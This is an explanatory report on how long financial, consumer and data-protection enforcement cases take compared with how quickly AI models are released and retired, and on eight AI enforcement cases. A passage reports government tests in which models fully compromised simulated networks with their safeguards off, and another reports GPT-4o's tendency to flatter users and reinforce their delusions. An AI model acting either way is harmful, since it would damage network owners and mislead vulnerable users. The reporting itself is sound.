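The median operation that the FCA closed in 2024/25 had taken between two and four years. In 2025/26 the median was between four and five years, but this doesn't mean that the FCA slowed down. It closed fewer very old operations than the year before, and their share rose because it closed only ten that were two to four years old, down from 41.

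The year 2024/25 was probably the unusual one, since the FCA was deliberately cutting its caseload. Its open operations fell from 188 in March 2024 to 130 a year later, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025). It closed 81 operations that year, 42 of them without further action. In 2025/26 the caseload fell only slightly, to 127, and the FCA closed 36 operations, 16 of them without further action.

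Dropping a weak case can be the right decision because it frees investigators for stronger ones and ends the uncertainty for people who may have done nothing wrong. The FCA's figures don't show how many of the abandoned cases were weak and how many had become too old or too expensive to pursue.

The strongest evidence of progress comes from the FCA's open operations. In 2025, HSF Kramer criticised the FCA because almost 60 percent of its open regulatory investigations (those that don't involve possible crimes) had lasted more than two years. By March 2026 that share had fallen to 20 percent, or 7 of 35. Part of the fall is due to newly opened cases, as the FCA opened 24 regulatory operations in 2025/26, up from 11 the year before. But the number of investigations older than two years also fell, from 19 to 7, so the FCA must have finished, dropped or passed on at least 12 of them.

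The oldest operations are mostly past the investigation stage. Of the 59 operations that had reached an internal decision committee, a tribunal or a court, 39 had been open for more than five years, and 25 of those were criminal cases. Faster investigation would do little to shorten these. The FCA keeps a criminal operation open after a conviction until the confiscation orders are settled, and two operations are on hold because a defendant has absconded.

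None of this measures how quickly the FCA limits harm, since it can restrict a firm's business at once while the investigation continues.

### Ten outcomes within 16 months

The FCA's main evidence that it has become faster is that ten of its operations reached a public outcome in 16 months or less between July 2024 and March 2026. According to HSF Kramer, the FCA compared the first five of these cases with an average of 42 months for investigations closed in 2023/24, in a response to a House of Lords committee. For several reasons, this comparison doesn't show that investigations now take well under half as long.

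The ten cases were listed because they were fast, while the 42-month figure is an average of fast and slow cases. Suppose an authority finishes ten cases a year, two in 12 months and eight in 49.5 months, for an average of 42 months. It could announce two quick successes every year without its average improving. The FCA closed 54 operations with enforcement action in the two years to March 2026, so the fast cases are probably a minority even of its successful ones.

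The 16-month figure also stops at a public outcome, while the 42-month figure runs until the investigation closes. An operation can stay open long after its first public outcome, for instance while the FCA pursues a second suspect or recovers the proceeds of a crime, so the same case could count as 16 months on one measure and 42 on the other. The 42-month average presumably also includes investigations that ended with no outcome, which can't be among the ten.

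Case selection may also matter. The FCA data don't identify the ten operations, so outsiders can't check whether they were simpler than usual or whether the firms had admitted everything at the start. The FCA also opened only two purely criminal operations in 2025/26, down from five the year before, while the number of regulatory operations more than doubled. Because criminal cases can spend years in court, this shift should eventually reduce the average duration even if each kind of case takes as long as before.

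A fairer test would follow every operation from the date it opened, and the published figures allow a rough version of this. The FCA opened 56 operations between April 2024 and March 2026. At the end of that period, 46 operations less than two years old were still open, so it had closed about ten of the 56, or 18 percent. The same calculation for the two years to March 2025 gives nine out of 48, or 19 percent.

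This test shows no increase in speed, but it could miss one because it includes dropped cases and leaves out operations that had produced a public outcome but remained open. The more recent group also had slightly less time to finish, because the FCA opened more of its operations in the second year. To settle the question, the FCA would need to publish the share of all operations opened in each year that reached a public outcome within 16 months.

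## How long consumer and data protection cases take

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took almost three years on average to bring a case in fiscal year 2023, about a year longer than the SEC's most recent average. Large European data protection cases can take twice as long, and most of the companies then appeal. Ireland's regulator oversees many of the biggest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. By February 2026 it had collected less than half a percent of the fines it had imposed on them.

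### Longer investigations at the CFPB

The CFPB enforces consumer law against banks, lenders and other financial companies. For several years it published the average time from opening an investigation to filing or settling a case. The figures in the table come from its *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Average months to file or settle (target: 24) | Share of actions begun on time | Target share |
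|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29 | 56% | 65% |
| 2021 | 31 | 38% | 65% |
| 2022 | 34 | 32% | 65% |
| 2023 | 35 | 17% | 65% |
| 2024 | not reported | 31% | 50% |

The improvement in 2024 may not be real. The performance report defines "on time" as within two and a half years, but the inspector general for the Federal Reserve and the CFPB describes a two-year deadline for fiscal years 2017 to 2021. If the CFPB extended the deadline in 2024, more cases would have met it even if none moved faster. The CFPB also lowered its target for the share of cases meeting the deadline that year and stopped reporting the average.

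The Federal Reserve OIG's *The CFPB Can Enhance Certain Aspects of Its Enforcement Investigations Process* (2024) examines what took up time in the investigations. The inspector general's staff sampled 15 of the 268 investigations that led to a case or closed without action between 2017 and 2021, and interviewed more than 20 enforcement officials.

In December 2017, a new acting director of the CFPB stopped enforcement staff from collecting data until he was comfortable with the agency's security. The hold lasted six months, a quarter of the two-year target, and an official said the staff could not make up the time because they still needed the same evidence. In another case, the company under investigation asked the CFPB to withdraw a demand for documents, which added about 278 days.

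The staff were also slow at steps they controlled. Under internal guidance, they were supposed to send the first demand for evidence within two or three weeks of opening an investigation. In 10 of the 14 investigations with such demands, they took 5 to 24 weeks. Internal review of a proposed case was supposed to take two weeks, but in three of the nine cases that led to action, it took more than seven weeks.

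Cases already in court slowed other investigations. Lawyers gave priority to litigation because judges set deadlines for it, which investigators mostly don't do for their own work. An agency that sues more companies willing to fight may therefore take longer to bring its next case, unless it hires more staff. The CFPB created 78 enforcement positions in September 2023, but it had little time to benefit from them.

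### Cases the CFPB dropped

The CFPB abandoned much of its caseload after the administration changed in January 2025. By October, it had permanently dismissed 22 pending enforcement actions and was trying to cancel or change orders in at least 20 settled ones, according to Protect Borrowers' *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB* (2025). A later campaign memo, *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), counts 47 dismissed or terminated cases and 10 that are probably still active. Under its new leadership, the agency had settled three cases and started one.

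The groups behind these counts oppose the changes, but the CFPB does not dispute the general picture. In its performance report, the CFPB says it has ended some settlements early and dropped cases "that never should have been brought", and accuses its previous leaders of punishing industries they disliked.

One of the dismissed cases was against Capital One, over interest on savings accounts. The CFPB sued on 14 January 2025 and dropped the case 44 days later, on 27 February. Including this case in the average time from filing to outcome would make the CFPB look faster. When a settled order is cancelled, the case has already been counted as finished, but customers who haven't yet received their money may lose it if the order is what obliges the company to pay.

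### How *AMG Capital* changed the route to refunds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer law across most of the US economy. For decades it obtained refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction and sets no time limit for doing so. Courts had interpreted this section as also allowing orders to repay customers.

In 2012, the FTC sued a payday lending business run by Scott Tucker, and a trial court later ordered about $1.27 billion in repayment. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that order in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), nine years after the FTC filed the case. It held that the FTC's power to seek an injunction lets it stop conduct but not make a company pay for what it has already done.

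The FTC can still use Section 13(b) to stop a practice quickly, so the ruling did not lengthen the time it takes to first restrict a company's conduct. To get refunds, the FTC must now often rely on Section 19, which covers only violations within three years of the FTC starting its action, as the National Law Review explains. If the company broke a specific consumer protection rule, the FTC can go straight to court. Otherwise, it must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings and wait for that order to become final. It can then sue for the money, but it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

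Under Section 19, a slow investigation reduces what customers can recover. Suppose a company overcharges its customers by $10 million a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2024. The FTC opens an investigation in January 2025 and sues for breach of a rule in January 2027. Before *AMG Capital*, it could have sought all $50 million. Now it can seek only the $10 million overcharged since January 2024, and if the investigation takes another year, it can seek none of the money.

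As in SEC cases, a tolling agreement can pause the time limit, and the FTC routinely asks companies under investigation to sign one. If the company in the example had signed one in January 2025, the FTC could have recovered $30 million. The FTC argues that companies also benefit, because they get time to gather documents and explain themselves.

### Three FTC cases from start to refund

The FTC does not seem to publish regular figures on how long its consumer cases take, so the length of each stage can be seen only in particular cases. The table shows three well-known cases, with dates taken from public announcements and court disputes.

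| Case | Opening to filing | Filing to final order or settlement | From then to first refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Prime subscriptions) | March 2021 to June 2023: 27 months | to September 2025: 27 months | to November 2025: 7 weeks |
| Epic Games (unwanted purchases in *Fortnite*) | not public | December 2022 to March 2023: 3 months | to December 2024: 21 months |
| Ring (access to customers' home videos) | not public | settled on filing in May 2023 | to April 2024: 11 months |

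Amazon contested its case until a trial had begun, but could then pay most customers automatically because it already had their account details. Epic settled at once, but players waited much longer for their money because the FTC had to invite claims and check them. Three large, solvent companies that all settled are weak evidence about the typical case, but their cases suggest that how long payment takes depends heavily on whether anyone knows who the victims are.

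The FTC may find it harder to move quickly in future. About 250 employees left in fiscal year 2025, nearly twice the usual number.

### Why one authority leads each European case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018. Each country has its own data protection authority, so a company active across the EU could face more than two dozen investigations of the same practice. To prevent this, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main European base. People can still complain to their own authority, which passes the complaint on. A company with no base in the EU has no lead authority and can face action from any of them.

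Before the lead authority decides, it sends a draft decision to the other authorities, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority doesn't accept an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, for a binding ruling.

Objections can widen a case as well as change its outcome. In December 2022 the EDPB told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to carry out new investigations of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in addition to those it had just finished. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By then, it had been unclear for more than two years whether the DPC had to carry out the new investigations.

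Most disagreements between authorities are resolved with less conflict. In a 2025 case about Microsoft's refusal to give a user a copy of their data, one authority objected to the DPC's draft, the DPC revised it, and all the others accepted the new version.

### Complaints by the year they arrived

A Data Protection Commission report groups cross-border complaints by the year they arrived, which avoids the distortion of averaging only finished cases.

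| Year received | Complaints led by Ireland | Concluded by 30 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from May) | 156 | 92% |
| 2019 | 400 | 89% |
| 2020 | 305 | 80% |
| 2021 | 267 | 73% |
| 2022 | 154 | 25% |
| 2023 (to April) | 11 | 0% |

If complaints arrived evenly through the year, those from 2022 were about 10 months old on average when the DPC counted them, and those from 2021 were about 22 months old. If the DPC also handled both groups at a similar pace, the typical complaint probably took between one and two years. But 8 percent of the 2018 complaints were still open after more than four years.

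Translation causes a good deal of this delay. When the DPC writes to a complainant in another country, that country's authority translates and passes on both the message and the reply. Each exchange takes at least three months on average, and some complaints need three or four, which can take a year. Other complaints wait for a larger inquiry into the same company, as 22 percent of open complaints did in April 2023.

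By the end of 2025, the DPC had concluded 1,519 of the 1,927 cross-border complaints it led, or 79 percent. That percentage has risen slightly since 2023, but the number of open complaints has also grown, from 318 to 408. In 2025 the DPC concluded 208 complaints, 43 percent more than in 2024, but received 315 new ones.

Part of that increase reflects a change in when the DPC counts a complaint as finished. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, told the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) that staff had concentrated on old complaints and had also begun to define each complaint more narrowly. Previously, the file stayed open if someone received the data they had asked for and then questioned the legal basis for holding it. Now the DPC closes the file once the person has the data. Doyle also said the office was taking longer to respond to new complaints, because people were using AI to write more of them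 and it was often unclear what they were complaining about.

### Is an amicable resolution a result?

Critics think these completion rates overstate the DPC's performance. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, calculated that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved, meaning the DPC had not produced a draft decision. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, later calculated that only 1.3 percent of cases before data protection authorities across the EU ended in a fine.

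These counts are compatible with the DPC's own. Of the 975 complaints it had concluded by April 2023, 83 percent ended in an "amicable resolution", in which the company does something that satisfies the complainant. Another 15 percent ended because the complainant stopped pursuing the complaint. The remaining 2 percent or so had other outcomes, including formal decisions. In 2025 the DPC closed 163 complaints amicably and issued decisions in six.

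Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) defends amicable resolutions as faster and less expensive, and says they give people what they asked for. They are voluntary, and if the complainant refuses one, the DPC prepares a draft decision on whether the company broke the law. The DPC can also point out that by April 2023 other authorities had concluded 49 percent of the complaints it had passed to them, compared with 75 percent of the complaints for which it was the lead authority, although it had passed on only 102.

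The DPC's case for amicable resolution is strongest for complaints about a single person's data, which are common. In 2025, 42 percent of the GDPR complaints it received were about access requests. A former customer who wants a copy of their file gains little from a formal ruling three years later. Amicable resolution works badly when the complaint is about how a company treats everyone, because the company may satisfy the complainant and continue the practice without a ruling on whether it is legal.

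Rulings of that kind usually come from the DPC's formal inquiries, which are much slower. The DPC issued ten final decisions in 2025 and had 87 inquiries open at the end of the year. At that rate, it would need almost nine years to finish them all, even if it opened no more. In October 2019, for example, the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It completed the investigation reports 17 months later, in March 2021, but did not issue a draft decision until December 2025, almost five years after that.

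### Meta's €1.2 billion fine

The largest GDPR fine so far went to Meta, Facebook's parent company, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies might obtain it. Schrems first complained about these transfers in 2013. In August 2020, after the EU's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for transatlantic transfers, the DPC opened the inquiry that led to the fine.

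| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| DPC opens the inquiry | August 2020 | |
| Court-ordered pause ends | May 2021 | 9 months |
| DPC sends its draft to the other authorities | July 2022 | 14 months |
| EDPB rules on their objections | April 2023 | 9 months |
| DPC issues the final decision | May 2023 | 1 month |
| EU court ruling clears the way for Meta's appeal | February 2026 | 33 months |

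The DPC's draft would have ordered Meta to suspend the transfers without fining it. Other authorities objected, and the EDPB instructed the DPC to add a fine. This process took nine months and made the penalty far heavier, but it also gave Meta a second decision to challenge. Meta appealed in Ireland and challenged the EDPB's ruling at the General Court, in a case DAC Beachcroft lists as T-325/23.

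The challenge then had to wait for a case about another company. In 2021 the DPC had fined WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, €225 million after a similar intervention by the EDPB. The General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's complaint about the EDPB's ruling because the ruling was addressed to the DPC. After more than four years of litigation, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on 10 February 2026 that WhatsApp could sue, according to ByrneWallace Shields' *CJEU ruling on challenging EDPB decisions*. It sent the case back to the General Court to decide on its merits.

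That ruling "unlocked" Meta's own appeal, according to *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* (Newman, 2026). By then the appeal had lasted as long as the inquiry. No decision seems to have been reported since.

The order to stop the transfers, the main practical remedy, came ten years after Schrems's complaint and was out of date within two months. ITPro's *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine* reported in May 2023 that Meta would have to suspend the transfers. In July, before the deadline for doing so, the European Commission approved an agreement with the United States that gave companies a new legal basis for sending data there.

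### Why the fines go uncollected

An Irish data protection fine isn't payable until a court has confirmed it. The usual explanation is that Ireland's constitution reserves the administration of justice largely for judges, so courts might strike down a law that let an agency impose and collect very large penalties by itself.

A company has 28 days to appeal a fine. If it doesn't, the DPC asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, which is normally a formality. In June 2025 the DPC fined the City of Dublin Education and Training Board €125,000 over a data breach that affected about 13,000 people who had applied for student grants. The Board accepted the findings, and the court confirmed the fine in December. It was the only fine the DPC collected in 2025, when it imposed more than €530 million in fines.

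If a company appeals, the DPC can't collect any of the fine until the case is over. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* counts 15 decisions against large technology companies, 13 of which the companies have challenged. Business Recorder reports that the DPC has collected €17.5 million of more than €4 billion in fines. Meta paid €17 million of that in 2022 as a single fine, and Twitter paid the remaining €450,000.

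Even a company that expects to lose can gain from appealing. If Meta can borrow at 5 percent and its €1.2 billion fine accrues no interest, each year of delay saves it about €60 million, far more than its lawyers are likely to cost.

Some appeals are slow because the law is new and courts haven't settled its basic rules. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 over targeted advertising. Before hearing the appeal, the High Court agreed to decide what kind of appeal the law allows, including how closely a judge should review the DPC's decision and whether a company can introduce new evidence. It held a three-day hearing on these questions in December 2025. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) shows that the questions were still undecided two years after the fine. Once the Supreme Court answers them, later appeals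 should be able to skip this stage.

Courts can also suspend orders that require a company to change its conduct. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for letting staff in China access Europeans' data, and gave it six months to comply with the law or stop the transfers. TikTok told the High Court that obeying the orders would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, neither of which it could undo if it later won. In November the judge suspended the orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok tell its users more about the transfers and do what it could to speed up the case. The DPC appealed the suspension. By June 2026, after another court ruling, it was reconsidering the ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

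TikTok had also falsely told the DPC throughout the inquiry that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it disclosed that it had found some there, and the DPC had to open a second inquiry.

### Where the time goes

The balance between investigation and appeal depends mostly on whether the company fights.

| Irish case | Up to the DPC's decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| City of Dublin Education and Training Board, €125,000 | 6 years 7 months from the reported breach | 6 months, finished |
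| LinkedIn, €310 million | about 6 years from the complaint | at least 2 years |
| Meta transfers, €1.2 billion | 2 years 9 months from the start of the inquiry | at least 2 years 9 months |
| WhatsApp, €225 million | 2 years 8 months from the start of the inquiry | at least 4 years 5 months |

The first two rows, unlike the last two, start from a breach report and a complaint, so they include any wait before the DPC opened an inquiry. Even so, the Dublin case shows that a DPC decision can take more than six years even when the organisation eventually admits everything and the fine is small. Appeals can't explain that delay. Google's case was slow to reach a decision and may now be slow in court too. The DPC opened an inquiry into Google's use of location data in February 2020, and Google went to court over the resulting €403 million fine in November 2026 (O'Loughlin, 2026, *Google launches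 challenge to €403m data protection fine in High Court*).

Appeals are the bigger obstacle to collecting money from large companies, because an appeal can last longer than the investigation and the company pays nothing in the meantime. The years before the decision usually matter more for stopping a harmful practice, because the company can normally continue it during the inquiry but needs a judge's permission to ignore an order after the decision.

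The DPC can sometimes get results without either stage. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an unnamed company was selling the precise locations of people's phones. Within four months, the DPC had identified the company and persuaded it to suspend its use of Irish users' location data. This gave people in Ireland some protection, but the suspension was voluntary, so it doesn't count as a binding restriction, and the investigation was still open.

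Formal cases may also speed up, since new EU rules will set deadlines for cross-border investigations from 2027. Those deadlines will apply to the authorities but not to the courts that hear appeals.

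## How fast AI products change compared with the length of a case

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI released a new flagship model every 67 days on average. At that pace, it would release ten more during a 23-month investigation and 27 during a five-year case. A ruling on one model's behaviour may therefore arrive after the company has withdrawn it, although a ruling on how a company advertises or collects data usually still applies.

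### How often new models appear

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and, for the last model, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Flagship model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
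| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The seven intervals add up to 467 days, an average of 66.7 days. The list leaves out smaller, cheaper and specialised models, so OpenAI's whole range changes more often than this.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept almost the same pace. It released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and six more Opus models by 22 September 2026, or one every 69 days. (This calculation assumes that the earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* fall exactly a year after release, as they appear to.) Google's larger Gemini models came out every 119 days on average between November 2025 and November 2026, but at uneven intervals. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the latest only 28 days after its predecessor. Google's faster and cheaper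 Flash models came out every 35 days between May and September 2026.

A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI lets developers request "chat-latest", a label for the model currently in ChatGPT, and it changed the model behind that label four times between May and October 2026. In September it fixed a bug that had made two models released three days earlier worse at understanding images, and it advised customers to rerun their tests. An investigator who tests a model twice under the same name may therefore be testing two different products.

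### How long models stay in service

Old models stay available for some time after their successors appear. The next table shows how long developers could use several models through an API, the interface that connects other companies' software to a model. The end dates come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google Cloud and, for Gemini 4 Argon, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

| Model | Released | End of service | Days |
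|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 604 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 491 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 481 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (scheduled) | 63 |
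| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 |

Most of these models lasted between 12 and 20 months. The shortest-lived are all Google's, and two date from the second half of 2026. Google now replaces some models by automatically sending requests for the old model to its successor, so a customer's software may switch models without the customer deciding to.

An average of the table would be too low because it leaves out models still running, just as an average of finished cases leaves out open ones. Some models last much longer, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is due to shut down in January 2027 after 891 days.

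### Cases measured in product generations

The SEC recently took about 23 months on average from opening an investigation to filing a case, and many of the cases the FCA closed in 2025/26 had lasted more than five years. Dividing these periods by OpenAI's release interval gives

23 months = 700 days, and 700 ÷ 67 = 10.4 generations

5 years = 1,826 days, and 1,826 ÷ 67 = 27.3 generations

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a generation.

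| What counts as one generation | Days | In 23 months | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Google's Flash models | 35 | 20 | 52 |
| Gap between OpenAI's flagship models | 67 | 10 | 27 |
| Gap between Anthropic's Opus models | 69 | 10 | 26 |
| Gap between Google's larger models | 119 | 6 | 15 |
| Service life of GPT-5 | 491 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

The five-year figures assume that companies keep up their 2026 pace, and nobody can know whether they will. Companies also choose version numbers partly for marketing, and a release 28 days after the last one may change little that matters to a regulator.

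The last row is the most useful for an authority that wants to change a product. An authority that opened a 23-month investigation on the day GPT-5 came out would have filed its case in July 2027, about seven months after the model's shutdown, and real investigations start later than release day. No authority described in the earlier sections could have completed an ordinary case during the 56 days that Gemini 3.7 Flash was in service.

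### How quickly users arrive

A new AI product can reach many people before an authority opens a case. OpenAI said that its video app Sora passed a million downloads in under five days in autumn 2025, although only invited users in North America could join. According to the company, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million that October.

That is a doubling in under eight months, but growth can't continue at that rate, because ChatGPT would have had about 6.7 billion weekly users after another 23 months. For established products, replacing the model is probably a bigger concern than user growth. When a company puts a new model into an app that hundreds of millions of people already use, any fault can reach all of them within days. An authority then can't count on having time to investigate while few people use the model and the harm is still small.

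### Eight months of progress in hacking

Tests by the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK government, show how much AI models can change during part of a case. The institute measures how far models get in attacking simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model was the first to take over one of these networks completely, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to succeed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

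On 1 December the institute published results for a much harder network, which had been reviewed by security specialists and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

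The test made the attack easier in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Even so, the progress took less than eight months, about a third of the length of a 23-month investigation. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for 89 days when the results came out.

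Even specialists found the pace hard to predict. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models have exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over 23 months, tasks would become about 7 times as long if their length doubled every eight months, and about 30 times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. An authority that opened a case in late 2025 and planned for the slower rate could have badly underestimated the danger its order would have to address.

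### When turnover weakens a case

Rapid turnover hinders a case most when an authority has to show how a particular model behaved. Outsiders can no longer test a model after it is retired, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. The company has promised to preserve the weights of its past models, which would let an investigator with legal powers examine one years later. But a chatbot's answers also depend on its hidden instructions, filters and connected tools. Unless the company has kept those and the users' chat logs, running the old weights may not reproduce the harm.

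Authorities get some warning before a company retires a model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models but sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. An authority that already knows about a problem could use this time to run its own tests and order the company to keep the evidence. If it learns of the harm only after the model is retired, it has to rely on whatever evidence the company chose to keep.

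An order can also be worded too narrowly to cover every model with the same fault. VentureBeat describes one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training made it especially prone to flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. OpenAI planned to end developers' access to the chat version in February 2026, but two dated versions from 2024 remain available until January 2027. An order against only the chat version would not cover those two, and an order against every version of GPT-4o would not cover a successor with the same fault. An order requiring OpenAI to test any chatbot it offers for this fault would cover all of them.

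Sometimes the harm changes form. Suppose an authority had responded to the April hacking results by requiring developers to block the attacks that worked on the weakly defended network. By December, models could find their own way into a network with no known weakness. Companies could then obey the order without removing much of the danger.

Product turnover matters much less when the violation is a business practice. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "clinically proven" to detect skin cancer and repeats the claim for ten successive versions without testing any of them. The authority has to prove what the company claimed and what evidence it had, which it can do from advertisements and internal records. Each new version extends the violation and may increase the fine. Even if a later version were good enough to make the claim true, the company would still owe refunds to customers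 who bought earlier ones. Most of the European data protection cases described earlier also concern practices, such as sending data abroad, that continue across product versions.

### Orders that cover later products

An authority can avoid part of the problem by writing its order to cover a type of conduct by the company instead of a named product. US law allows this within limits. In 2006 an appeals court upheld an FTC order against Telebrands, which had made misleading claims for an electronic exercise belt, even though the order also covered similar claims for other products. Courts consider how serious and deliberate the violation was, whether the company had broken the law before, and how easily it could transfer the practice to another product. The last factor favours broad orders for AI, because a company can easily repeat an advertising claim or a method of collecting data with its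 next model.

FTC orders usually last 20 years, so they can stay useful for a long time. A 2012 order barred Facebook from misleading users about the privacy of their information. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken this order, partly through a face recognition setting it had introduced in 2017. The order covered this setting even though the setting didn't exist when the FTC wrote the order. Enforcement still wasn't quick, because the FTC had to investigate the new conduct.

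A broadly worded order can be too vague to enforce. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a "reasonably designed" data security programme. The judges held that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell the company what to do. LabMD had stopped operating four years earlier. A similar order to make all future models "reasonably safe" would probably face the same objection. An order that names the test, the pass mark and the type of product is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date sooner.

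### Orders to delete models

A company that trains a model on unlawfully gathered data keeps most of the benefit even if it has to delete the data, because the model still reflects what was in the data. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to delete the models as well, a remedy often called algorithmic disgorgement.

The agency first did this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. A 2022 settlement with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) covered models built on children's data, and a 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid covered images from its stores.

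In three of these four cases, the company or product was gone before the order came. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018, Everalbum closed its photo app about five months before its settlement, and Rite Aid stopped using its face recognition system in 2020. The Rite Aid order still limited the company's future conduct by banning it from using face recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years.

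Whether a deletion order still has any effect after a company replaces a model depends on how it made the replacement. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information. The table shows how similar wording would apply to a modern developer.

| How the company made the new model | Would the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| It trained the old model further | Yes, because the new weights come from the old ones |
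| It trained a new model on the same data | Yes |
| It trained a new model partly on the old model's answers | Arguably, so the order should say so explicitly |
| It trained a new model on lawful data only | No |

In the first two situations, replacing models quickly makes a deletion order more severe. If a developer released ten successors during the investigation and built each on the one before, it would have to delete all eleven models. In the last situation, the company loses only an old model it may no longer need. Everalbum continued in business as Paravision, which said that its newest face recognition model, released four months before the settlement, used no data from the app's users. The company may still have gained sales or experience from the unlawful data, which a deletion order cannot take back.

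An authority also has to prove how each model derives from the data, which requires training records that the company controls. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case and the other three companies settled, so these orders don't show how a court would treat a developer that contested one. A judge might hesitate to order the destruction of a model with hundreds of millions of users if only a small part of its training data was unlawful. An authority therefore has a reason to act before other products come to depend on the model, or at least to order the company early to keep the disputed data out of its next model.

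## How authorities have responded to AI harms so far

Authorities have restricted some AI products within days of a problem becoming public, but sanctions have come slowly and often haven't lasted. In eight prominent cases, courts have annulled or companies are still contesting every sanction except a five-year ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. That ban came more than three years after Rite Aid had switched its system off, and the company has since closed all its stores.

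### Eight cases by date

| Case | Conduct began | Problem became public | First official step | First binding restriction | Sanction | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, facial recognition (US) | 2012 | July 2020 | not public | 19 December 2023 | same day: five-year ban | last stores closed in October 2025 |
| Clearview AI, face database (UK) | by 2019 | January 2020 | July 2020: investigation | 18 May 2022, but on hold during the appeal | same day: £7.5 million fine | under appeal in December 2025 |
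| ChatGPT, personal data (Italy) | 30 November 2022 | March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 2 November 2024: €15 million fine | fine annulled on 18 March 2026 |
| Grok, sexualised images (UK) | by December 2025 | by early January 2026 | 5 January 2026: regulator contacts X | none by 15 January 2026 | none by 15 January 2026 | investigation open on 15 January 2026 |
| Grok, sexualised images (Malaysia) | by December 2025 | by early January 2026 | by 12 January 2026 | 12 January 2026 | none known | service restricted on 12 January 2026 |
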